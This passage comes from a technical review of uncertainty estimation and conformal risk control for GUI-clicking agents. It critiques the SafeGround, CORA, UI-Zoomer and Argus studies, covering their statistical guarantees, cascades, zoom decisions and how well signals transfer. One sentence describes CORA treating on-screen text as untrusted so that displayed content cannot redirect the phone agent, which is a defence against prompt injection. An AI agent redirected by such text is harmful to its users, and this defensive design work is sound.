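3. It computes an upper limit for the true error rate among accepted clicks, the Clopper-Pearson bound:

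$$
U(\tau) = \max\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le X) \ge \delta\}.
$$

4. It tries every calibration score as a cut-off and keeps the largest one for which $U(\tau) \le \alpha$.
5. In use, the agent executes a click if its score is at or below the cut-off. Otherwise it declines or passes the item to a stronger model.

In step 3, $\text{Bin}(n, R)$ is the number of errors in $n$ independent clicks that each go wrong with probability $R$. The experiments use $\delta = 0.05$, so the bound is the highest error rate at which $X$ or fewer errors would still occur at least 5% of the time. With 20 errors in 100 accepted clicks, the observed rate is 20% but the bound is about 28%. With 150 accepted clicks, an error rate of at most 34% can be certified only if no more than about 40 of the clicks are wrong.

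With no errors at all, the bound has a simple form. The chance of $n$ correct clicks in a row is $(1-R)^n$, and setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

$$
U = 1 - \delta^{1/n} .
$$

At 95% confidence, certifying an error rate below 5% takes 59 accepted clicks without an error. Certifying a rate below 0.5%, the limit for the payment, takes 598. If one of the accepted clicks is wrong, the numbers rise to 93 and 947.

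The cascade experiments in *SafeGround* use a fifth of ScreenSpot-Pro for calibration, or about 316 items. Even if a model got all 316 right and the cut-off accepted every one, the bound would be 0.94%, so this calibration set is too small to certify the payment limit with any risk score.

### Searching for a threshold weakens the guarantee

*SafeGround* claims that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error rate among accepted clicks is no higher than $\alpha$. Its proof shows this for a single cut-off fixed in advance. The algorithm, however, tries up to $N$ cut-offs on the same labels and keeps the largest that passes, which creates more chances for an unsafe cut-off to pass by luck.

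Suppose the true error rate is slightly above 5% at every cut-off, so none should pass a 5% limit. A cut-off that accepts 59 clicks passes if none of those clicks is wrong, which happens about 4.8% of the time. The table shows the effect of also trying cut-offs that accept 93 and 124 clicks.

| Cut-offs tried | Passes if | Chance that at least one passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 59 clicks | no errors | 4.8% |
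| 59 or 93 clicks | at most one error in 93 | 7.5% |
| 59, 93 or 124 clicks | at most two errors in 124 | 9.3% |

The chance of a false certificate nearly doubles with three cut-offs. SafeGround may try 316, but the chance doesn't grow in proportion because neighbouring cut-offs accept almost the same clicks. The problem is also smaller than in this example when the score is good, since the strictest cut-offs are then safe and only those near the boundary can pass wrongly. Still, the 95% in the guarantee isn't proven for the procedure the paper runs.

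SafeGround presents its method as an application of *Learn then Test* (2021) but leaves out the correction that framework uses to address this problem. *Learn then Test* treats each candidate setting as a hypothesis to test and corrects for the number of tests, or uses a bound that holds for all thresholds at once.

This problem has two easy fixes. An operator could choose 20 cut-offs before looking at the labels and use $\delta/20$ for each. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% would then take 117 accepted clicks with no errors, instead of 59. Alternatively, the operator could pick one cut-off using half of the labelled clicks and certify it on the other half. This needs no correction because the operator tests only one cut-off on the second half.

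The experiments don't settle how much the omission matters. *SafeGround* repeats the random split into calibration and test items 100 times and reports that the average test error rate stays below $\alpha$ for every model. But the guarantee limits how often a calibration set produces an unsafe cut-off. The average could stay below $\alpha$ even if a fifth of the splits produced cut-offs whose true error rate exceeded it. Counting the splits in which the test error rate exceeded $\alpha$ would be more informative, although some would exceed it only because the test set is finite.

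### When the screens in use differ from the calibration screens

Even a corrected guarantee holds only if the clicks made in deployment resemble the calibration clicks. Formally, the calibration clicks and the new click must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

A change in the mix of targets is enough to invalidate the error guarantee. Suppose accepted clicks are wrong 10% of the time on text and 40% of the time on icons. If 80% of accepted clicks in calibration are on text, the overall error rate is 16%. For a user with 80% of accepted clicks on icons, the rate is 34%, even though the model and the cut-off are the same.

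A partial remedy is to weight the calibration clicks so that their mix matches the mix in use. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026), a safety controller for phone agents, does this by app. It weights each calibration action by its app's share of the actions in use divided by that app's share of the calibration actions, and keeps the weight between a fixed minimum and maximum. If an app accounts for 20% of use but only 5% of calibration, its calibration actions each get a weight of 4, provided that is within the limits. The operator can estimate each app's share of use without labels by logging which apps the agent uses.

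Weighting corrects for how often each app appears, but not for a redesign that makes the agent worse at using one of them. It also can't help with an app that has no calibration actions, because there is nothing to weight. The maximum weight keeps a few actions from dominating the calculation, but the weighted mix of apps then no longer exactly matches the mix the agent faces in use.

The guarantee is also an average over accepted clicks. A 5% overall error rate can mean 1% on large buttons and 30% on toolbar icons, and the calculation does not prevent errors from concentrating on the clicks where they do the most harm. An operator who wants a 0.5% limit for payments has to calibrate on payment clicks, and ordinary GUI datasets contain few of them.

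### A tolerated error rate of one third

On ScreenSpot-Pro, *SafeGround* reports results for error-rate limits as low as 0.34. Five of its six models meet that limit, while the lowest GTA1-7B can meet is 0.46. No cut-off meets a stricter limit, because too many of the clicks with the lowest dispersion scores are wrong. The token-probability baseline often has no valid cut-off even at 0.38.

If this model and score can't meet an operator's 5% error target, the calibration step shows this before deployment.

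At a limit of 0.34, up to 34 of every 100 clicks that the agent executes without asking can land in the wrong place. Executing these clicks makes sense only if a wrong click is less than about three times as bad as asking. That may be true of opening the wrong tab, but it isn't true of sending a message by mistake. The limit is still an improvement for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which gets 58% of its clicks wrong when it executes all of them.

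ScreenSpot-Pro is hard for a model that gets a single attempt on the full screen, so these limits would be lower on easier screens or for an agent that can zoom. But the number of clicks needed to certify a given limit doesn't depend on the dataset. Kumar and colleagues advise against automatically approving high-confidence clicks in financial or medical work or when a click destroys files. Certifying a 0.5% limit takes 598 clicks without an error, which is a good reason to follow that advice.

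### Passing uncertain clicks to a stronger model

*SafeGround* can pass uncertain items to Gemini 3 Pro instead of asking the user. Gemini alone is right on 53.28% of the roughly 1,265 test items. The table shows the percentage accuracy of each local model alone and in a cascade with Gemini.

| Local model | Alone | Cascade, $\alpha = 0.34$ | Cascade, $\alpha = 0.42$ | Cascade, $\alpha = 0.50$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
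| Holo1.5-7B | 52.4 | 58.7 | 55.7 | 52.4 |
| Holo1.5-3B | 45.5 | 53.4 | 52.0 | 47.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.6 | 53.7 | 53.0 | 47.9 |
| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | 45.7 | 55.2 | 53.6 | 49.2 |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | 40.8 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 50.7 |
| GTA1-7B | 46.9 | – | – | 50.0 |

The best result, 58.66% with Holo1.5-7B, beats Gemini alone by 5.38 points, or 68 more correct clicks. The cascade gives the same answer as Gemini on every item it passes on, so the whole gain comes from the clicks that Holo1.5-7B keeps.

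The other local models help much less. At the same limit, the cascade beats Gemini by 24 clicks with either GUI-Actor model, by five with UI-TARS-1.5-7B and by two with Holo1.5-3B. It beats Gemini in 11 of the 27 feasible combinations of model and limit, ties in one and loses in 15. *SafeGround* nevertheless describes the improvement over Gemini as consistent across a wide range of limits. The accuracies also correspond to whole numbers of clicks out of 1,265, which suggests they come from one random split and not from the average of 100 splits.

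A cascade raises accuracy only if the local model is better than the stronger one on the clicks it keeps. Gemini's single attempts are easy to beat. GPT-5.4 with zooming tools scores 85.4% on this dataset, and replacing some of its clicks with local ones that may be wrong a third of the time would probably lower accuracy. The reason to use a cascade would then be to save money, and a fair test would compare accuracy at equal cost, including the ten local samples SafeGround needs per item.

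The error limit also covers only the clicks the local model keeps. Gemini's clicks have no certified error rate, and the best cascade as a whole is wrong 41% of the time, above the 34% limit the operator set. An operator who wants a limit for the whole system has to calibrate the stronger model too and allow it to decline to click.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control bounds an average loss without assuming any particular distribution of scores. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk as the expected loss on a new example, where the user chooses the loss. Feng and colleagues choose a loss that is 1 if an action is harmful and the agent executes it, and 0 otherwise. With $s_i$ as the risk score and $\ell_i$ as the harm label,

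$$
L_i(\tau) = \ell_i \,\mathbf{1}(s_i \le \tau).
$$

They then take the largest cut-off that satisfies

$$
\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1\right) \le \alpha .
$$

The added 1 accounts for the possibility that the new action is harmful. If the new action is exchangeable with the calibration actions, its expected loss is at most $\alpha$. This bound still holds after searching over cut-offs, because raising the cut-off never reduces the number of harmful actions. The error rate among executed clicks lacks this property, since it can fall when a higher cut-off lets in more correct clicks.

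For a risk budget of 1%, conformal risk control needs at least 99 calibration actions, while SafeGround's bound needs 299 accepted clicks without an error. However, conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the average risk over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a cut-off that exceeds the budget.

Feng and colleagues write that $\alpha = 0.01$ keeps harmful actions to 1% of autonomous ones, but their formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the agent holds back. If the agent proposes 1,000 actions and executes 100, of which 10 are harmful, the formula gives a rate of 1%, but 10% of the executed actions are harmful. If fewer than 1% of proposed actions are harmful, the agent can execute all of them and still meet the 1% limit.

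The rate per proposal is still useful, because multiplying it by the loss from a harmful action gives the expected loss per proposal. But the limit on this rate has to be well below the rate of harm without a safeguard, which may be very low in everyday use. Feng and colleagues' benchmark, Phone-Harm, has 150 harmful tasks and 150 benign ones, so a limit that looks strict there could be loose on an ordinary phone.

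Their risk score also has a different purpose from the signals for grounding errors, since it can flag an accurately aimed click on "Transfer" if the user only asked to chat. A fine-tuned VLM called the Guardian scores each proposed action from the user's goal, the screen and the recent history. A second model, the Diagnostician, examines each rejected action and recommends asking the user to confirm, reconsidering the action or stopping. To keep text on the screen from redirecting the agent, the software fixes the user's goal at the start and treats everything displayed as untrusted evidence.

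Kumar and colleagues applied conformal risk control to the click scores in Argus. With a 20% error limit, every score had a usable cut-off on ScreenSpot-v2, but only SAPLMA, SEP and CoCoA had one on ScreenSpot-Pro. The ScreenSpot-v2 result isn't evidence that the scores work, because the four open-weight models get only 4.5% to 12.2% of that benchmark wrong and so meet the limit even if they execute every click.

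The second result probably uses the error rate among executed clicks, or "selective error". If it used the error rate among all proposed clicks, even random scores would pass on ScreenSpot-Pro. For example, executing a random quarter of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's proposed clicks produces errors on only about 18% of all proposals. But selective error can fall as the cut-off rises, so the usual proof of conformal risk control doesn't cover it. The result is therefore not an error guarantee, though it is reasonable evidence of which scores can isolate a fairly safe group of clicks.

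### Zooming in only when the model is uncertain

A wrong decision to zoom usually wastes only a little time, so the threshold for zooming doesn't need an error guarantee, but it should avoid triggering zooms on easy clicks. *UI-Zoomer* reports that DiMo-GUI, a method that repeatedly crops every screenshot, lowered accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 from 81.84% to 77.20% and raised the running time from 36 minutes to 6 hours 43 minutes. On easy screens, cropping removes surroundings that the model was using to find the target.

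UI-Zoomer decides whether to zoom by drawing eight boxes at temperature 0.9. It measures how much each pair of boxes overlaps, using intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. It then adds the average overlap to the average token confidence:

$$
S = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \text{IoU}(\mathbf{b}_i, \mathbf{b}_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i ,
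$$

where $c_i$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities for box $i$. If $S$ is above a cut-off, the agent clicks the centre of the box that overlaps by more than half with the most others. Otherwise it zooms in.

Overlap accounts for the size of the target, unlike Argus's fixed 50-pixel limit. If two boxes of the same size are offset horizontally by 10 pixels, their IoU is 0.92 for a 240-pixel-wide menu row but 0.33 for a 20-pixel-wide icon. UI-Zoomer is therefore more likely to zoom on small targets, where zooming helps most.

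Adding token confidence may help less than it seems. The sum ranges from 0 to 2, and the cut-off for the model UI-Venus-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro is 1.0. MAI-UI-8B had an average token probability of about 0.94 on that dataset. If UI-Venus-7B's confidence were similar, an average overlap of 0.06 would be enough to skip the zoom.

To choose the crop, UI-Zoomer first discards the two boxes whose centres are farthest from the median centre. It then computes a spread in each direction from the remaining $K = 6$. Horizontally, with centres $x_i$, their average $\mu_x$ and widths $w_i$, this is

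$$
\sigma_x^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_i (x_i - \mu_x)^2}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \left(\frac{w_i}{4}\right)^2}_{\text{size of the element}} .
$$

The crop is a square around the average centre, with side

$$
\max(2\gamma\sigma_x,\; 2\gamma\sigma_y,\; 512 \text{ pixels}).
$$

Suppose the boxes for "Copy Path" are 240 by 24 pixels and their centres have a standard deviation of 100 pixels horizontally and 200 vertically. The spreads are then 117 and 200 pixels. With $\gamma = 2.5$, the value for UI-Venus-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, the crop is 1,000 pixels wide. If all six boxes coincided, the crop would shrink to the 512-pixel minimum. The model makes one more prediction on the enlarged crop at temperature 0, and code converts the result back to screen coordinates.

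On ScreenSpot-Pro, this raised accuracy from 27.6% to 41.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 48.7% to 61.4% for GUI-G²-7B. UI-Venus-7B's accuracy rose from 24.4% to 33.7% on UI-Vision, but only from 94.0% to 94.9% on ScreenSpot-v2.

Zooming can find targets that repeated sampling misses. In creative software, UI-Venus-7B hits 15.4% of icons in one attempt, and 24.5% are hit by at least one of eight samples. No method of choosing among those eight could do better than 24.5%, but UI-Zoomer reaches 31.5%. For icons in programming tools, the three figures are 22.8%, 32.4% and 37.2%.

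These gains may be somewhat inflated because the researchers tuned the cut-off and $\gamma$ separately for each combination of model and dataset. An operator would need labelled screens to do the same. The DiMo-GUI result isn't a controlled test of the decision to zoom, since DiMo-GUI crops several times and in a different way. A fair comparison would run UI-Zoomer with and without its cut-off, using the same crops.

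The method doesn't correct an error when all eight samples agree on the wrong icon, because it then never zooms. It can also fail when six samples land on the wrong icon and two on the right one, because it discards the two correct samples and the crop may leave out the target.

### Drawing a disk around the click

Kumar and colleagues use conformal click disks to estimate where the target might be, rather than only whether the click is wrong. Each disk is a circle around the click that should contain the centre of the target box with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

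The simplest form uses the same radius for every click. On the calibration set, code measures the distance $R_i$ from each click to the centre of its target box and sorts the distances. The radius is

$$
\hat r = R_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil ,
$$

where $R_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest distance. If the new click is exchangeable with the calibration clicks, its distance is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. It is therefore among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With 316 calibration clicks and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 286. With fewer than nine calibration clicks, $k$ would exceed $n$, and no finite radius would guarantee 90%.

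Two other forms let the radius vary with the risk score. In their standard versions, they work as follows:

- The normalised disk divides each calibration distance by $s_i$, an estimate of the typical miss distance based on the risk score. It takes the $k$-th smallest ratio $\hat q$, and gives a new click the radius $\hat q \, s(x)$. If $\hat q$ is 3, a click with an estimate of 20 pixels gets a radius of 60, and one with an estimate of 200 gets a radius of 600.
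- The quantile-regression disk first fits a function $g$ that predicts the 90th percentile of the distance from the risk score. It then takes the $k$-th smallest value of $R_i - g(x_i)$ and adds it to $g(x)$ for the new click. This corrects the prediction by a fixed number of pixels instead of a multiple.

The fixed and normalised disks came within one percentage point of 90% coverage in most tests. The quantile-regression disks covered 3 to 5 points more than necessary and were larger.

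Gemini 3.1 Pro on ScreenSpot-Pro was an exception. Its fixed disks fell short of the 95%, 90% and 80% goals, covering 92.6%, 88.4% and 79.5% of targets. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between calibration and test clicks. But both came from random splits of one set of clicks, which makes them exchangeable, so a systematic mismatch would be surprising.

A missing correction is a more likely cause. Kumar and colleagues define the radius as the plain $1-\alpha$ quantile, without the $n+1$ in the formula above. The omission hardly matters with 316 calibration clicks, but it does with 60. Gemini's run had about 60 if it used a subset of 300 items, as its ScreenSpot-v2 run did. A common way of computing the plain quantile would then give average coverages of about 93.5%, 88.7% and 79.0%, close to the observed values.

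### How large the disks are

The radii given earlier for the open-weight models, 132 to 269 pixels on ScreenSpot-v2 and 833 to 1,547 on ScreenSpot-Pro, are for fixed disks with 90% coverage. Kumar and colleagues state that normalised disks can shrink the radius by 40% to 60% when the underlying score is calibrated, but their four examples fall short of this.

| Model and dataset | Fixed radius (pixels) | Normalised radius (pixels) | Reduction |
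| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B, OSWorld-G | 743 | 481 | 35% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,469 | 1,076 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, OSWorld-G | 837 | 620 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,124 | 900 | 20% |

The text refers readers to an appendix for the other combinations, but the appendix has no table of them. Until numbers supporting the larger reductions are published, 20% to 35% is the better estimate.

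On a 3,840 by 2,160 screen, a disk with a radius of 833 pixels covers about a quarter of the area, which is room for more than 370 targets of the average ScreenSpot-Pro size. A disk with a radius of 1,547 pixels covers nearly three-quarters of the screen if the click is in the middle. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the normalised disk reduces the share of the screen covered from 69% to 44%.

The disks are this large because 90% coverage requires them to reach the target even for most of the clicks that missed. POINTS-GUI-G-8B gets 58.3% of ScreenSpot-Pro right, so its disk must also reach the target for roughly three-quarters of its misses. The radius therefore depends mostly on how far the missed clicks land from their targets.

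An agent could use the disk as a safety check, clicking without asking only if the disk contains no control that could do serious harm. This might work on ScreenSpot-v2, where the smallest disk is not much wider than a typical target. On ScreenSpot-Pro, nearly every disk would include a menu or toolbar with a destructive option, so the agent would ask almost every time. Normalised disks could still be useful for the safest clicks if their radii are small enough. Kumar and colleagues report only average radii, which don't show how many clicks would benefit.

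A circle also represents some kinds of uncertainty poorly. If the model can't choose between two buttons at opposite ends of a toolbar, a circle that includes both must also cover everything between them. A list of the two buttons would be far more useful to an operator.

Large disks may be more useful for deciding how far to zoom. A square crop enclosing the 900-pixel disk for Qwen2.5-VL-72B would contain the target's centre at least 90% of the time, on average, and would make the target's share of the image about two and a half times larger. UI-Zoomer's crops are often much tighter but have no guaranteed rate of containing the target. An operator could combine the two methods by finding, for each calibration click, the smallest $\gamma$ at which the crop contains the target, and using the $k$-th smallest of those values. Neither study has tested this.

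## Comparing confidence signals across models and interface datasets

An operator who has labelled a few hundred clicks to find the best confidence signal for one agent would like to keep using that signal after changing the model or the software. Argus suggests that this works fairly well among open-weight models and badly for API-only ones. Only the choice of signal carries over; Kumar and colleagues fitted every probe and probability map afresh on labelled clicks from each combination of model and dataset.

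### Measuring whether two cells rank signals alike

Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, measures how similarly two cells order the same signals. Rank the $n$ signals by AUROC in each cell, and let $d_k$ be the difference between the two ranks of signal $k$. Without ties,

$$
\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)} .
$$

Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders average 0. The table lists the AUROC on OSWorld-G for each of the eight signals that need only a model's output.

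| Signal | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share near the main click | 0.779 | 0.616 | 0.619 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.764 | 0.595 | 0.608 |
| Self-consistency | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.608 |
| Text similarity | 0.735 | 0.569 | 0.674 |
| IMGHEDGE | 0.672 | 0.567 | 0.590 |
| HEDGE | 0.644 | 0.590 | 0.620 |
| Stated confidence, one turn | 0.611 | 0.478 | 0.703 |
| Stated confidence, two turns | 0.531 | 0.549 | 0.770 |

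The signals rank similarly on Qwen and Claude ($\rho$ = 0.90), with none moving more than two places, even though most of them work much worse on Claude. The rankings on Qwen and GPT-5.4 are negatively correlated ($\rho$ ≈ −0.63) because the two worst signals for Qwen are the two best for GPT-5.4.

For the open-weight models, Kumar and colleagues computed $\rho$ across all 27 signals for each of the 120 pairs of cells. It averages 0.79 when the model stays the same and the dataset changes, and 0.69 when the dataset stays the same and the model changes. The overall average of 0.705 implies about 0.68 for the 72 pairs that differ in both, so changing the dataset as well as the model lowers $\rho$ only slightly more than changing the model alone. With only four models, the gap between 0.79 and 0.69 is weak evidence that models matter more than datasets.

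The best signal can differ between two datasets even when $\rho$ is high. The highest value in Argus is 0.969, for POINTS-GUI-G-8B on OSWorld-G and ScreenSpot-Pro. The top three signals on OSWorld-G are relative Mahalanobis distance, SEP and SAPLMA, in that order, and the same three lead on ScreenSpot-Pro in reverse order. Signals that do badly nearly everywhere, such as plain Mahalanobis distance, also raise $\rho$ without helping anyone choose among the good ones.

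A more useful measure is how much AUROC an operator would lose by using the same signal everywhere. Compared with the best signal in each of the 16 open-weight cells, SAPLMA would lose 0.010 on average and at most 0.080, for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on ScreenSpot-v2. SEP would lose 0.012 on average. So for open-weight models, it hardly matters that the best signal changes from cell to cell, as long as there are labels to fit a probe.

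### From open-weight to API-only models

Kumar and colleagues compared each of the 12 API-only cells with Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the same dataset, using the eight shared signals. The average $\rho$ was +0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to +0.37.

Having fewer signals doesn't explain the drop, because pairs of open-weight models on the same dataset still average 0.62 with the same eight signals. The choice of reference model doesn't seem to explain it either. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is an awkward reference because its sampling results on ScreenSpot-Pro are at chance level, but substituting Qwen2.5-VL-7B and recalculating from the published AUROCs gives about +0.09.

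Although the average correlation is near zero, some of the rankings appear to be related. Four of the 12 correlations are statistically significant at the 5% level, two positive and two negative, while chance would produce fewer than one. The average correlation is +0.39 for Claude, −0.04 for GPT-5.4 and −0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kumar and colleagues call Claude's transfer consistently positive, but two of its four values are slightly below zero. The interval is probably too narrow because it treats the 12 pairs as independent, although they share four reference rankings and three vendors.

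Kumar and colleagues attribute this to losing access to the model's internals, but none of the eight signals uses internals, so that can't be the direct cause. The same formulas also transfer well between open-weight models, and the API-only models don't agree with one another either, with an average $\rho$ of 0.13 over 66 pairs. More likely causes are differences between the models and in how the software handled their answers, including the format failures that may explain Gemini's very high scores for stated confidence.

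Using one signal throughout loses much more performance on API-only models than on open-weight ones. Two-turn stated confidence is the best single signal across the 12 cells, but it scores on average 0.062 below the best signal in each cell, about six times SAPLMA's loss on open-weight models. The share near the main click loses 0.085, or 0.037 without Gemini. An operator with an API-only model should test several signals on labelled clicks from that model before picking one.

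### Specialist training and model size

Kumar and colleagues also compared the two general models with the two GUI specialists. They report that attention signals, stated confidence and perturbation signals have lower AUROCs for the specialists on all four datasets, by an average of 0.015, 0.037 and 0.029 respectively. The table averages the AUROCs of all signals in each family over the four datasets, so weak signals such as plain Mahalanobis distance lower the hidden-state average.

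| Family | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B (4-bit) | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | POINTS-GUI-G-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token | 0.779 | 0.694 | 0.731 | 0.713 |
| Sampling | 0.750 | 0.652 | 0.710 | 0.602 |
| Hybrid | 0.781 | 0.719 | 0.818 | 0.695 |
| Attention | 0.780 | 0.753 | 0.783 | 0.721 |
| Hidden state | 0.715 | 0.692 | 0.714 | 0.710 |
| Stated confidence | 0.577 | 0.571 | 0.557 | 0.517 |
| Perturbation | 0.681 | 0.681 | 0.723 | 0.581 |

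POINTS-GUI-G-8B accounts for the whole loss in attention and perturbation signals. UI-TARS-1.5-7B does at least as well as either general model on both. It is also the cleaner test of specialist training, because it has the same underlying network as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while POINTS-GUI-G-8B has a different one. Compared with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B scores 0.05 lower on token signals, 0.04 lower on sampling signals, about 0.04 higher on both hybrid and perturbation signals, and the same on hidden-state signals. One pair of models can't establish a general rule, but these results don't support the claim that specialist training weakens attention or perturbation signals.

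Advice for "specialists" as a group is therefore risky. Kumar and colleagues recommend against relying mainly on token signals for specialists on the three harder datasets. But for POINTS-GUI-G-8B, the best token signal on each of those datasets is within 0.005 of the best signal outside the hidden-state family.

The effect of size is clearest for token signals, which are worse for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model than for the 7-billion-parameter one on every dataset, by 0.051 to 0.098. Sampling signals lose 0.04 on average, excluding the suspicious ScreenSpot-Pro run. However, Kumar and colleagues also compressed the larger model to 4-bit weights to fit it on their hardware, and compression can change token probabilities. Separating the effects of size and compression would require running the smaller model in 4-bit form as well.

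### What each level of access allows

Argus compares only two levels of access, all internals or text alone. Some services also return token probabilities, and the published results show roughly how much that intermediate level would help. The table reports the AUROC of the best available signal in each open-weight cell, averaged over the four datasets.

| Access | Signals available | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | POINTS-GUI-G-8B |
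| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text output only | 8 | 0.769 | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.662 |
| Text and token probabilities | 19 | 0.804 | 0.785 | 0.826 | 0.736 |
| Full model | 27 | 0.826 | 0.831 | 0.852 | 0.835 |

The average across models is 0.75 with text alone, 0.79 with token probabilities added, and 0.84 with full access. Choosing the best of 27 signals rather than the best of eight inflates the bottom row a little. Full access helps far more with POINTS-GUI-G-8B, which tends to repeat its wrong clicks, than with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, whose clicks scatter more. Adding PACE, the place-weighted token score that Argus doesn't include, might raise the middle row.

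The best signal in each API-only cell averages 0.76, about the same as the top row. The average varies widely by vendor, from 0.87 for Gemini to 0.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Claude.

The levels also differ in the resources they need. A hidden-state probe needs labels but no extra calls, while output-only signals need several calls or a follow-up question. On OSWorld-G, Argus took about 32 minutes to collect all the samples and answers for its signals with Qwen2.5-VL-7B (about 3 seconds per instruction) and 6.7 hours with the 72-billion-parameter model (about 43 seconds per instruction).

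The GPT-5.4 run on ScreenSpot-Pro cost $85.75, which is 5 cents per instruction if it covered all 1,581 items, or 29 cents if it covered only 300, the size of the scored subset for Gemini on ScreenSpot-v2. Gemini was the cheapest of the three APIs on ScreenSpot-Pro, at a projected $11.

### How much the AUROCs would change on new screens

Kumar and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals. For relative Mahalanobis distance with POINTS-GUI-G-8B on OSWorld-G, the AUROC is 0.820, with a 95% interval from 0.815 to 0.824. They computed this interval by resampling the results of their 50 random splits, so it measures only how precisely they know the average over splits. With 5,000 splits of the same screenshots, it would shrink to about 0.819 to 0.821.

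An operator needs to know how much the AUROC would vary on a fresh set of similar screens. A standard approximation, which Hanley and McNeil published in 1982, uses the numbers of wrong and right clicks, $n_w$ and $n_r$. With $A$ as the AUROC,

$$
\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_w-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_r-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_w\,n_r}, \qquad
Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A} .
$$

POINTS-GUI-G-8B gets 65.9% of the 564 items in OSWorld-G right, which is about 372 correct clicks and 192 wrong ones. With these counts, the standard error is 0.020 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.86, about nine times as wide as the published one. Leaving out the 54 items with no target barely changes this.

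AUROC estimates are also less precise when errors are rare. On ScreenSpot-v2 the same model makes only about 57 errors, so its AUROC of 0.843 has a standard error of 0.033 despite the 1,272 items. On ScreenSpot-Pro, with roughly 660 errors, the standard error is 0.009.

The significance tests have the same flaw. Kumar and colleagues compared the best and second-best signals in each cell with a signed-rank test on the 50 splits. For POINTS-GUI-G-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro, SAPLMA leads SEP by 0.007 with a p-value of $1.8 \times 10^{-15}$. This is the smallest value the test can return with 50 pairs, and it means SAPLMA scored higher in every split. But the splits share most of their items, so the test almost counts one result 50 times. A lead of 0.007 could easily reverse on new screens. Both probes also lead the best token signal in that cell by about 0.10, which is large enough that it almost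 certainly wouldn't reverse.

The benchmark also reports few item counts, and some of the samples seem smaller than readers would assume. For a signal that needs no training, the standard deviation over random 80% subsets should be about half the standard error on the full set, so one can estimate the number of items from it. The estimates are about 1,550 items for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro and 1,230 for POINTS-GUI-G-8B on ScreenSpot-v2, both close to the true sizes. For UI-Vision, the estimate is only about 400 to 600 of the 5,479 items, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4 on the two ScreenSpot sets, it is 300 to 350, which would put the cost of its ScreenSpot-Pro run nearer to 29 cents per instruction. The released per-item records could confirm or correct these estimates.

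Kumar and colleagues state that they used only calibration data to select signals, but their tables name the winner in each cell by its average test AUROC, which an operator wouldn't have. Choosing winners this way somewhat inflates their scores. Kumar and colleagues advise re-ranking the signals on a calibration set from the new model. With 113 items for calibration, a fifth of OSWorld-G, POINTS-GUI-G-8B makes about 38 errors, and an AUROC of 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.045. That is precise enough to rule out a signal that performs at chance, but not to choose among the top five.

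### The same applications in calibration and test

Part of the trained probes' lead could come from how Argus splits its data. If a model were wrong 20% of the time in half of the applications and 60% of the time in the other half, a score based only on the application, not the individual click, would have an AUROC of 0.71. That score would be no better than chance on an application missing from the calibration set.

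The table shows how often screenshots and applications repeat. The counts and the label problems discussed below come from *VenusBench-GD* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which compares existing datasets with the new one it introduces.

| Dataset | Items | Items per screenshot | Applications | Items with label problems (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 1,272 | 1.74 | not given | 10.8 |
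| ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,581 | 1.00 | 23 | 4.6 |
| OSWorld-G | 564 | 2.25 | 8 | 14.2 |
| UI-Vision | 5,479 | 4.64 | 83 | 10.4 |

When a random fifth of the items is used for calibration, a test item can share its screenshot with a calibration item. If every screenshot had the average number of items, this would happen to about 15% of test items on ScreenSpot-v2, 24% on OSWorld-G and 56% on the full UI-Vision. It can't happen on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the probes do best.

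Repeated applications are harder to rule out as an explanation for the probes' lead. ScreenSpot-Pro has about 69 items per application and OSWorld-G about 70, so a random split puts nearly every application on both sides of the split. Only the probes and the Mahalanobis distances could benefit from this overlap, because signals that need no labels can't learn which applications are hard.

Nobody seems to have measured how large the advantage is. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a probe in one cell and using it in another as a follow-up, and they list the fitted probes among their released files. Holding out whole applications within one dataset would be a less demanding test and closer to what operators need, since an agent will eventually encounter a program that nobody has labelled.

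### Wrong labels and second valid targets

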